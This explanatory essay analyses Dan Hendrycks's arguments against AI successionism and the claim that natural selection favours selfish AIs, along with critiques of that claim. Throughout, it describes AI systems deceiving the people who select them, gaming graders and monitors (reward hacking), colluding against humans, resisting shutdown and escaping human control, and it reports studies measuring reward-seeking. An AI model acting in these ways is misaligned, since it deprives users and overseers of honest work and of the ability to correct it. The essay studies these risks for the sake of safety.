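# Dan Hendrycks's critique of AI researchers who welcome human replacement

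## Who welcomes replacement by AI, and why does Hendrycks answer them?

Some well-known people in artificial intelligence believe that AIs will take control of the future from humans, and that humans should accept this or even be glad of it. Writers on the subject call this "succession", whether humans live on under AI control or die out. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has criticised the idea twice. In a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argued that competition would tend to produce AIs that spread at human expense, and that being favoured by natural selection is no reason to welcome them. In 2026 he responded to a different argument for accepting replacement, that AIs might be happier than humans.

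In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks quotes Google co-founder Larry Page, leading AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Sutton had written that superhuman AI would be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". Hendrycks calls such views "deeply alarming" and expects most people to agree. He also answers them because his paper urges people to counteract the evolutionary pressures on AI, and readers who think those pressures lead to a good outcome would see no reason to do so.

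Hendrycks himself has ties to the AI industry. He became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page on a Singapore government site, still listed him in that role in April 2025, with a salary of one dollar and no equity. In November 2024 he also began advising Scale AI, another AI company, for twelve dollars a year (Fortune, 2024). He was still executive director of the Center for AI Safety in 2026, when it hired a former xAI leader as its president, according to its announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*. His second attack on succession, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), appeared in a magazine that he edits and his centre funds, according to his author page there, AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*.

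### Sutton's position

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession, either to AIs or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. First, no government or organisation imposes a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will go past human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

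The argument depends most on the step about government. If states could agree to limit AI development, researchers might not build a superintelligence even if they knew how. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that computer chips offer a way to limit development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that if nobody could get the huge stocks of chips and the energy that data centres need, companies could not keep racing at anything like their present pace.

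Sutton opposes such control. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he rejects "centralized control based on fear/safety" in favour of decentralised cooperation. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reported his warning that central authorities could abuse their power and turn authoritarian. He told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). So one premise of the inevitability argument describes a situation that Sutton also wants to keep. He could reply that humanity has never had a common government and is unlikely to get one in time, but that would make succession probable rather than inevitable, since it would still depend in part on people declining to coordinate.

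Sutton is more guarded about whether succession would be good than the short quotations suggest. He told Patel that it could turn out well, less well or badly. But he encourages people to think positively about it, for two reasons. First, humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligence would mean they had succeeded. Second, he asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: dust, which ends up as stars; the planets that stars make; life; and now designed entities. Living things replicate, so parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but Sutton thinks designers will understand the minds they make and can therefore change them in new ways and at new speeds. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

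The pride depends on the understanding, which Patel questioned by pointing out that great power might pass very quickly to entities "we don't fully understand". Sutton predicts in his second step that researchers will eventually reach that understanding, but his argument doesn't guarantee that they will reach it before the AIs gain power.

Sutton also compares AIs to children. Humans could regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as alien and be horrified. To Sutton this feels like a choice, and he finds it puzzling that people hold so strongly to something they could choose. Patel answered that kinship alone would not reassure people, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power. Sutton replied that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons or states, that he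 considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", and that humans should not feel entitled to the future because they were here first. Patel granted that a Russian in the last years of the tsars had cause to want change, but would have wanted to know what kind of change before supporting it. He suggested that people act toward AIs like good parents, who pass on sound values without planning their children's careers. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and added his own condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

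That condition sits badly with the rest. If succession arrives whatever anyone wants, then the people who object to it have not volunteered.

Sutton was also asked about AI causing human extinction. AI Frontiers quotes him as answering that if humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He does not assert that humans are holding the universe back, but he does concede that their extinction would be acceptable if they were. A critic can fairly object to that concession without claiming that he asked for extinction.

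### Page, Schmidhuber and Verdon

The evidence for Page's view is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recounted a debate between Page and Musk, and described Page as believing that digital life is the next step in the evolution of the cosmos, that this step is "natural and desirable", and that things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. In 2023 Hendrycks correctly presented these words as Tegmark's description, but his 2026 essay is less careful and attributes a shortened version to Page as reported speech. Musk owns the company that Hendrycks has advised.

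Schmidhuber has said that "in the long run, humans will not remain the crown of creation", and that this is acceptable because there is grandeur in being a small part of a scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. He offers this as consolation for something he expects, and he does not call on anyone to hasten it.

Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, belongs to the effective accelerationism ("e/acc") movement. AI Frontiers quotes him as writing that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe, and that people should follow the "will of the universe". A person could agree with the remark about the human form and want humans only to change themselves, not to be replaced.

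### A forecast, a piece of advice and a judgement of value

These statements combine three claims that need separate support: a forecast that AIs will take over, advice that people should not resist, and a value judgement that the takeover would be good.

The forecast that AIs will replace humans does not establish the advice not to resist, since people who expect a war can still work to prevent it. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps and still wanted to steer AI towards an outcome that is good for humans. Hendrycks shares much of the forecast, since he thinks evolutionary pressure will favour AIs unless people act against it, but he advises people to resist. Someone can also accept the advice not to resist without thinking that replacement would be good. They might dread it but believe that resistance is hopeless, or that the world government needed for it would be worse. And someone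 might think a world of contented AIs would be better than the present one without expecting it to come about.

AI Frontiers quotes Sutton's forecast that "succession to AI is inevitable" and his advice that "we should not resist succession". He is less consistent about whether succession would be good. The newsletter Turing Post quotes him as saying that having AIs as successors "need not be viewed as bad in any way", which stops short of calling it good. But in the abstract of his talk, he writes that one can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that people should in that case embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Hendrycks objects on moral grounds to this step from forecast to welcome, because he argues that what evolution tends towards need not be good.

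### Two motives for wanting replacement

By 2026 Hendrycks had concluded that he had a second group to answer. In the AI Frontiers essay he defines "successionism" as the belief that AIs should replace humans, and he divides those who hold it by motive. Accelerationists, as he uses the word, want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. He describes their outlook as a surrender to fitness and "in many ways" a doctrine that might makes right. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, no matter who experiences it. If AIs could get far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a utilitarian might conclude that the resources should go to AIs.

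Hendrycks needs a different argument for each group. Showing that evolution is a poor guide to what is good won't persuade a utilitarian who cares only about happiness. His reply to the utilitarians is a rival ethical theory, Eigenism, in which an agent gives more weight to the wellbeing of those it has closer connections with. He regards them as the greater danger because he believes they have more influence in AI companies, and that a theory about wellbeing sounds kind enough for employees to promote openly.

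People who welcome replacement fit these two categories only loosely. Hendrycks puts Sutton among the accelerationists, but Sutton's remark about extinction depends on what would make the "best universe", and he doesn't define "best". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a wider range of attitudes in 2024, none of which requires a theory about fitness or total happiness. Some people he had met think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to other species and cultures. Others regard AIs as humanity's children, or pursue their own short-term goals and don't much mind what follows. Critch also suspected that many people would find it beautiful to give up the human future for an AI they love.

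### How common are these views?

The only figures are Critch's estimates. In the AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks cites his estimate that about 5% of AI professionals think AIs will be fitter for survival and that humans should therefore embrace extinction as the fate of almost every species. Critch estimates that about 10% think AIs will be morally superior and that the universe would be better off if they replaced humans entirely.

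These estimates are one man's impressions. When Critch gave a similar range in 2024, more than 1% of AI developers and perhaps as many as 10%, he based it on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive. Those conversations are some evidence, particularly on a subject that people may avoid in a questionnaire. But the colleagues were not a random sample, and someone known for worrying about extinction may hear more startling opinions about it than most people do.

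Hendrycks also concludes more from the figures than they support. He uses the 10% to support a claim that utilitarian reasoning is more common among AI leadership, although the estimate is for AI professionals in general. And he counts everyone in that 10% as a utilitarian. But calling AIs morally superior most naturally means that they would behave better than humans, and a person could believe that without believing that only total happiness matters.

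Others also report that the view has influential adherents, though they give no numbers. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price called the group the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and their opinion "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. Krueger told the Canadian committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, pleaded for AI to remain a tool. Critch fears that even a minority who tolerate an economy run by and for machines will gain power as that economy grows.

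Hendrycks suspects that there are more accelerationists than it seems because they keep quiet at work. His example is Michael Druggan, an xAI employee who expressed accelerationist opinions on X. Shortly afterwards, Druggan announced that he no longer worked at the company because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". The case makes it plausible that others stay silent, but it doesn't show how many. It is also a single departure, from a company whose founder had argued against Page's view.

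### The dispute over the word

Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the term "successionism" because it names one faction and omits a larger one. Torres, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the far future, distinguishes people who want AIs built from scratch to displace humanity from people who want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many in the second group strongly oppose AI successionism, but Torres argues that they are pro-extinctionists too, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would soon let them die out. Torres's examples are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up to have his brain digitised after death, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that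 digital minds might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

Torres is right that the boundary is unclear. Sutton's own forecast falls on both sides of it, allowing for succession by augmented humans as well as by AIs. The charge of pro-extinctionism is harder to sustain. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out, and bases the charge on a prediction of what posthumans would do once they were in control. Even if the prediction is correct, Amodei's hopes could lead to extinction without his wanting it, because he might not foresee that result or might not believe it would happen.

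Those who do use the word define it in different ways. In the Vox passage that Torres quotes, AI successionists think it wrong even to align AIs with human values. That definition would exclude people who would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI, a group that a forum post, *Why I am not a successionist*, describes as a large fraction of the AI safety community. Hendrycks's definition includes them. His warning about utilitarians also covers people who would never endorse extinction but might risk it for a much happier universe. Critch's estimates do not cover that last group, because he was counting people who are comfortable with extinction itself.

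## Why would natural selection make AIs selfish, and does the argument hold?

Hendrycks begins his answer to the accelerationists by predicting what humanity's successors would be like. In the 2023 paper, he argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition between companies and between countries would weaken safety measures. He concludes that the most influential future AIs will probably be selfish and that humans could lose control to them.

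In the technical sense used here, an organism or an AI is "selfish" when it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mothers to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions gentle with every cub would die out, because its carriers would leave fewer cubs of their own.

Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. In an appendix, he applies it to an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, one that users grow so fond of that they would protest at losing it, and AIs that help each other but not humans. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AIs will spread, but it also makes the result less alarming, because a program that puts typists out of work is still far from threatening human control of the future.

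### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions under which it operates, and Hendrycks argues that AIs meet all of them.

The first condition for natural selection is variation, meaning that individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AIs to exist at once, since armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their agents accordingly. The second is retention, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify existing AIs, and they reuse old designs and data even when they train a new one from scratch. The third is differential fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the AIs that are cheaper or more accurate, and rival firms imitate those AIs.

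Hendrycks is right that AIs meet these conditions, but so do many harmless things, including musical genres, languages and car designs, all of which he lists himself. He notes that car designs are not agents and that political parties cannot exist without people, whereas AI agents might one day survive without people. He also says that once the conditions hold, the only open question is how intense the selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if many different kinds exist and if competition is fierce.

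Intensity affects how fast a population changes, however, and not which way. The direction depends on which traits lead people to copy an AI.

### How a looser rule could spread

In Hendrycks's main mechanism, companies set the limits on their own agents. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law", or lets it take the risk when the profit would exceed the fine. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use those, but occasionally it will profit from an undetected crime and do better than its law-abiding rival. Other firms see the agent's results but not how it achieved them, and they copy it. Firms also come to check their agents less and give them vaguer goals and more authority, because those that hold back lose business.

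To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose businesses use 100 agents, 10 lax and 90 strict. In each generation, they replace every lax agent with an average of 1.2 copies and every strict agent with one. The next generation has 12 lax agents and 90 strict ones, so the lax share rises from 10% to 11.8%. If the copying rates stay the same, it passes half after 13 generations. This can happen even if no agent wants to spread and no business wants a population of lawbreakers.

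The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, describes such changes in general. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it in its standard form, which in simpler notation is:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w · Δz) / W

Here z is an agent's trait (1 if lax, 0 if strict), and w is the number of copies the agent leaves. Z and W are the averages of z and w, so Z is the share of agents that are lax. Cov is covariance, which is positive when lax agents leave more copies than strict ones, and E is the average over all agents.

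The first term measures selection. In the example, the average of w times z is 0.12, and the product of the two averages is 1.02 × 0.1, or 0.102. The covariance is the difference, 0.018. Dividing it by 1.02 gives about 0.018, the rise of 1.8 percentage points.

The second term measures transmission, or how far copies differ from their originals. It is zero here because the copies are exact. If developers retrained 15% of the copies of lax agents to be strict, the second term would cancel the first and the lax share would stay at 10%.

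Inspectors could also hold the lax agents back. Suppose they catch and withdraw a fraction p of the lax agents in each generation before anyone copies them. Each lax agent then leaves 1.2 × (1 − p) copies on average. If p is above one sixth, that is less than one copy, and the lax agents' share falls. If inspectors caught 10%, lax agents would still become the majority, but not until the twenty-ninth generation.

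The equation describes change but does not explain why businesses would make 1.2 copies rather than 0.9. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* to account for past changes, and they caution that forecasting later ones requires further assumptions. The thirteenth-generation figure assumes that for twelve generations nobody reacts to the growing number of lax agents.

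### Why AIs might cooperate with each other but not with humans

Evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms behind this behaviour and concludes that they would promote cooperation among AIs more than between AIs and humans.

Reciprocity means helping another individual in the hope of a returned favour or a good reputation. It works only while the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and highly capable AIs might likewise gain little from cooperating with humans. But while people own the computers and decide which agents to copy, they control an AI's fitness and so have something to offer. Reciprocity would fail once AIs could get hardware and make copies without human help, so its failure cannot explain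 how they would stop needing that help.

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when r·b > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping siblings spreads when the benefit is more than twice the cost. If the rule is extended to software, two exact copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, while an AI and a human have a relatedness near zero, so almost no benefit to the human would be large enough for selection to favour an AI that helps. Hendrycks words the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. He adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs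 to treat them as people treat cows.

The same rule limits how far AIs would cooperate with one another. Hendrycks acknowledges in his appendix that an agent may do better by competing with agents unlike itself than by colluding with them. Kin selection would therefore favor cooperation more reliably among copies of one model than among AIs from rival companies.

Group selection can favour cooperation when cooperative groups outcompete others. But groups made up entirely of AIs would beat a mixed group of humans and AIs unless the humans contributed something. Hendrycks also warns that group selection can make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others. He doesn't think people can count on smarter AIs being more moral, either.

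His countermeasures include better training objectives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, inspection of AIs' internal workings, and coalitions of AIs that restrain selfish ones. He also wants regulation and international cooperation to reduce the competitive pressure. He considers none of these measures sufficient alone.

### Breeders and wild animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AIs, but then predicts the AIs' traits as if no one were guiding the selection.

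Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. People likewise decide which AIs to develop, release and withdraw, and will probably try to weed out those that seem selfish or deceitful. If enough buyers in the numerical example had these preferences, the copying rate for lax agents would fall below one. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety, since armies may breed lethal AIs just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

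They also note that AI development differs from typical biological evolution because firms borrow ideas from each other and engineers redesign systems in large leaps. This difference matters less to the argument, because a looser rule can spread through imitation as easily as through inheritance, and a firm can carry it into a completely new design.

Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding and replies in his appendix that people choose AIs under competitive pressure, so their choices reflect what keeps them in business more than what they would ideally want. A company that insists on strict agents may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

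Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has not made aviation or nuclear power more dangerous. Both have become much safer, under pressure from customers, regulators and the courts. For example, security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am.

But airline passengers have a strong reason to choose a safe airline, because they are on board if the plane crashes. When an AI agent breaks the law unnoticed, its owner gains and someone else bears the loss. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity, and regulation has been correspondingly strict. To make copying lax agents unprofitable, regulators would have to catch enough of them or impose large enough penalties.

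Boudry and Friederich concede that this may be harder for AI than for reactors, because AI has so many uses and engineers understand its workings poorly. They do not think either difficulty would itself favour selfishness. For most of history, breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about DNA.

Hendrycks also answers that AIs could deceive the people selecting them. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. An AI might similarly behave well until its developers released it. Boudry and Friederich find this nearly circular, since an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them. They add that for natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers correcting it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

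Their charge of circularity works against an AI that schemes to protect its own aims, but it is weaker against the lax agents in the example, whose owners gave them the looser rule. Suppose inspectors catch some of these agents more often than others. An agent caught 30% of the time leaves 0.84 copies per generation, while one caught 5% of the time leaves 1.14. Inspection would remove the agents that are easier to catch and leave the rest, so inspectors would have to keep improving to catch the same proportion.

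Similarly, penalising the cheating that an automated monitor detects during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026).

Boudry and Friederich do share Hendrycks's worry about AIs that "go feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed without human control. If AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the two philosophers would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Such a competition might arise by accident, or someone might set it up on purpose. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their own evolution to blind selection when they could plan it. That is a fair objection to a Darwinian forecast, but it should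 not reassure humans much, because AIs that plan their own evolution have already escaped human control.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, why Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments if he saw such danger, instead of the kind of formal model that biologists and economists routinely use.

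One reason to doubt that natural selection would make AIs selfish is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Some buyers may want ruthless agents, but Cowen does not look for ruthlessness when he hires an assistant and doubts that everyone else does. Another reason is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to motivate someone whose work the employer cannot fully observe. People might stop investing in AIs that did no useful work under such contracts.

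Hendrycks argues that an AI can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful, and that human trainers may reward it for telling them what they already believe. Contracts have a related weakness, because an agent that breaks the law unnoticed may deliver the results its contract rewards.

Cowen is right, though, that the paper lacks the numbers needed to settle the question. The lax agents in the example take over if their copying rate is 1.2 but die out if it is 0.95, and no one can tell from verbal argument alone which rate is closer to the truth.

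*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contains a formal model of roughly the kind he wanted. It treats the running copies of an AI as a population in which each copy's actions determine whether it keeps running. For instance, a customer gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. The model combines these decisions into a single quantity, how often each action earns a reward in each situation.

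The same model covers sandboxes, which are closed test environments where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. Completing the task always earns a reward there, even if a human judge would have disapproved. Cowen's assumption that AIs evolve to please people would therefore hold less well if much of the selection took place in sandboxes, because people would design the environment without judging what the agents did in it.

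### Which traits spread in training

Researchers have recently begun to measure how traits spread during reinforcement learning. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so researchers can treat a model's possible answers as a population under selection. Soubki and colleagues derived the Price equation for this case and tested it on small language models.

In one experiment, they gave models multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint about the answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on the models' answers by the end. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the habit spread where following the hint was better than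 guessing.

The researchers call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and curled tails. The result complicates the case for domestication, since breeders can control every choice and still produce traits they never intended. But deferring to a wrong hint is not selfish in Hendrycks's sense unless it also helps the AI spread at someone's expense. The experiment measured how a habit spread through a model's answers, not whether it would lead more people to adopt the model.

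Reward-seeking, in which a model tries to score well with whatever grades it, is closer to what Hendrycks had in mind. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions acted more in line with what the grader rewarded.

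A model that satisfies its grader against its users' wishes reinforces its own behaviour to their detriment. This resembles selfishness in the 2023 paper's sense, but falls far short of an AI spreading through the economy by displacing people. The effect may also depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

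In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research present a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Their theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently varied training, even if it is very rare at first. If these models are right, companies that train AIs for a wide range of jobs could encourage reward-seeking without intending to. That would support Hendrycks's claim that selection can work against developers' wishes, although the pressure would come from the training method and could exist without competition between firms.

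Developers can also select for good traits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training a model for qualities such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour on several other safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. These results are some evidence for Boudry and Friederich's view that people can breed AIs for docility. They do not show whether a company would keep using a docile model if a competitor were making more money with a laxer one.

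## If evolution favours AIs, is that a reason to welcome them?

Even if natural selection favours AIs over humans, people still have to decide whether to welcome the result. An accelerationist might say that newer forms of life have always displaced older ones, and that humans have no special claim to be the last. Among other answers, Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolution does not reliably lead to good outcomes, and that unchecked competition and haste would defeat the successionists' own goals.

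### What evolution favours need not be good

Hendrycks thinks many people who welcome succession confuse evolution with progress. He gives counterexamples, mostly from human life. Natural selection gave people a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which makes them prone to obesity where food is plentiful. It also favoured loyalty to kin, which he thinks left people with racist and xenophobic tendencies. Competition between businesses encourages fraud and monopoly, so governments regulate markets. Ideas can also spread while harming the people who hold them. Nazism, for example, won over millions of Germans and then led many of them to their deaths in war.

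These examples refute the view that winning makes a thing good. The charge of "might makes right" fits Verdon best, since he advises following the "will of the universe" and gives no reason except that the universe is heading that way.

The charge of equating fitness with goodness fits Sutton and Schmidhuber less well, because both value something other than success at spreading. Someone who did equate the two would have to welcome a mindless program that copied itself onto every computer and drove out humans and intelligent AIs alike. But Sutton is proud of succession because people would at last understand minds well enough to design them, and this program would have no mind to understand. Schmidhuber admires growing complexity, which selection sometimes reduces, as when tapeworms lost their gut.

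Sutton comes closer to the mistake when he suggests embracing AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach. An outcome can be inevitable without being good, and few people think death is good because it is inevitable.

The example of xenophobia is also a problem for Hendrycks. If people should overcome an evolved bias towards their own kin, a successionist can say the same about their preference for humans over AIs. Hendrycks could reply that love for one's own children has a similar origin, and hardly anyone considers it a defect. That is a good reply, but it means that an attitude's evolutionary origin counts neither for nor against it, so he would need another reason why humans may favour their own kind.

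### Would competition be good for the AIs?

Hendrycks argues that unchecked selection would be bad for the AIs that replaced humans as well. In nature, competitors evolve claws and shells, or toxins and antibodies, in arms races that cause suffering and use up resources. The species often end up no better off than their ancestors. AIs that competed without restraint might likewise live in perpetual conflict.

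Altruism is also hard to sustain under selection. Suppose each AI can give up 1 unit of computing time to help another, chosen at random, which gains 3 units. If they all help, each gains a net 2 units on average. But an AI that accepts help and gives none gains 3. If AIs with more computing time make more copies, the unhelpful ones will multiply until none help and none gain anything. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied outcomes of this kind, which are "evolutionarily stable" because no individual can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

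The result depends on AIs helping at random. Kin selection could still sustain cooperation among copies of one model, and rival AIs might agree to stop fighting. Hendrycks proposes a coalition to restrain selfish AIs, which he calls a "Leviathan". He wants humans to be part of it because AIs left to themselves might collude against people. But if a coalition can keep the peace among AIs, it could do so without humans in charge. A successionist could therefore accept his argument and conclude only that someone should restrain competition among AIs.

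The argument is weaker against people who mainly want more intelligence or complexity. Arms races produced intricate things such as antibodies and camouflage, and an accelerationist might accept a lot of conflict to get more intelligent machines. The point about suffering also applies only if AIs can suffer, and Hendrycks advises developers not to build AIs that can. If they followed that advice, the argument would rest only on waste.

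### Would AIs keep the values that made them seem worthy?

People value many things besides leaving descendants, such as beauty, pleasure and the company of those they love. Hendrycks fears that competition would strip AIs of these values. An AI that could edit its own code could change what it wanted, and some AIs might come to value fitness directly. They would devote themselves entirely to spreading and outcompete AIs that cared about anything else. He calls this "fitness convergence".

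Even a small difference would matter over enough generations. Suppose two kinds of AI start in equal numbers, and one spends 1% of its resources on art, so it leaves 99 copies for every 100 its rival leaves. After 100 generations, the artistic kind makes up about 27% of the population, and after 500, less than 1%. Hendrycks thinks that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

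This is his strongest argument against people who admire what AIs might become, because they can accept it without preferring humans. Schmidhuber hopes for greater complexity, but AIs under this pressure would keep only as much complexity as helped them spread. The argument doesn't work against someone who values fitness for its own sake, but few people would defend that position once they had distinguished fitness from intelligence and understanding.

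The conclusion needs strong assumptions, however. In the example, the artistic AIs lose ground because they spend resources on art, not because they value it. An AI could love art but put off making any until it had beaten its rivals, and would meanwhile spread as fast as an AI that loved nothing. It would also have a reason not to edit its values, since it would make less art if it stopped caring about art.

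Much therefore depends on whether the competition ends. If it never does, the AI can never safely begin its art. If one AI or a coalition wins outright, it can keep whatever values it has then. Humans are some evidence that selection doesn't have to remove other values, since people still use contraception and spend years learning the violin. Hendrycks could answer that people cannot rewrite their own desires and that a human generation takes decades.

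### How much would it cost to wait?

Hendrycks also argues that even someone who wants to fill the universe with intelligence should not rush. He writes that slowing down would at worst mean losing "a few colonized galaxies per year", which he considers negligible compared with the chance that rushing would ruin the whole future.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) gives supporting figures in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the range of anything that could leave Earth, even light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within range, in a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year and about three galaxies drop out. Ord estimates that the sphere loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume per year, or 1% in 50 million years. He assumes that the expansion will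 keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

To compare this loss with the risk of rushing, let p be the chance that the future goes well if people hurry, d the amount by which waiting raises that chance, and L the share of galaxies lost by waiting. If the value of a good future is proportional to the number of galaxies reached, and a bad future is worth nothing, waiting is better when:

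(p + d)(1 − L) > p

Suppose p is 50%. A ten-year delay loses two parts in a billion, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one in a billion. An increase of one percentage point would justify a delay of nearly 100 million years. Tegmark described Page as almost certain that free digital minds will produce a good future, but the lost galaxies would outweigh the risk only for someone extraordinarily certain of it.

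Some people can accept this arithmetic and still want to hurry. Tens of millions of people die every year, and someone who hopes AI will cure diseases may care much more about them than about distant galaxies. Others think waiting is dangerous. If each year of delay carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship that closed off the future, the expected loss from that risk would be five million times the loss from the missed galaxies. Sutton's fear that controls on AI would lead to authoritarian government is a reason of this kind. Someone who regards almost any AI as an acceptable heir will also see less to lose by rushing.

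Hendrycks's calculation is an argument against rapid succession, but it leaves open whether succession should ever happen. A patient successionist can agree with it completely and still plan for AIs to take over in a thousand years.

### Would more intelligent AIs be more moral?

People might also welcome superintelligent AIs in the hope that they would be morally better than humans. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people gradually extended their moral concern from family and tribe to other nations and races. If reasoning helped cause this, AIs that reason better than humans might extend their concern further.

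Hendrycks says that anyone who relies on this hope must believe three things: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans if AIs apply them, and that AIs that know them will act on them. He accepts that all three might be true but thinks it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on them. Even if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%.

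Hendrycks spends the most time on whether the moral truths would be good for humans. AIs that adopted Immanuel Kant's ethics might never lie to people or kill them, yet do little to help them live well. AIs might also draw up a fair social contract that leaves out humans, much as people leave out cows. Utilitarian AIs might decide to replace humans altogether. AIs might also fail to act on what they know is right, as people often do. Under the competition Hendrycks predicts, AIs that made sacrifices for moral reasons would tend to spread less than those that did not.

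A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can object that Hendrycks asks the wrong question. Hendrycks asks whether the AIs' morality would be safe for humans, but the successionist wants to know whether the resulting world would be good. Slaveholders were wrong to resist abolition even though they lost by it. If the true morality required humans to give up control, humans might also be wrong to resist.

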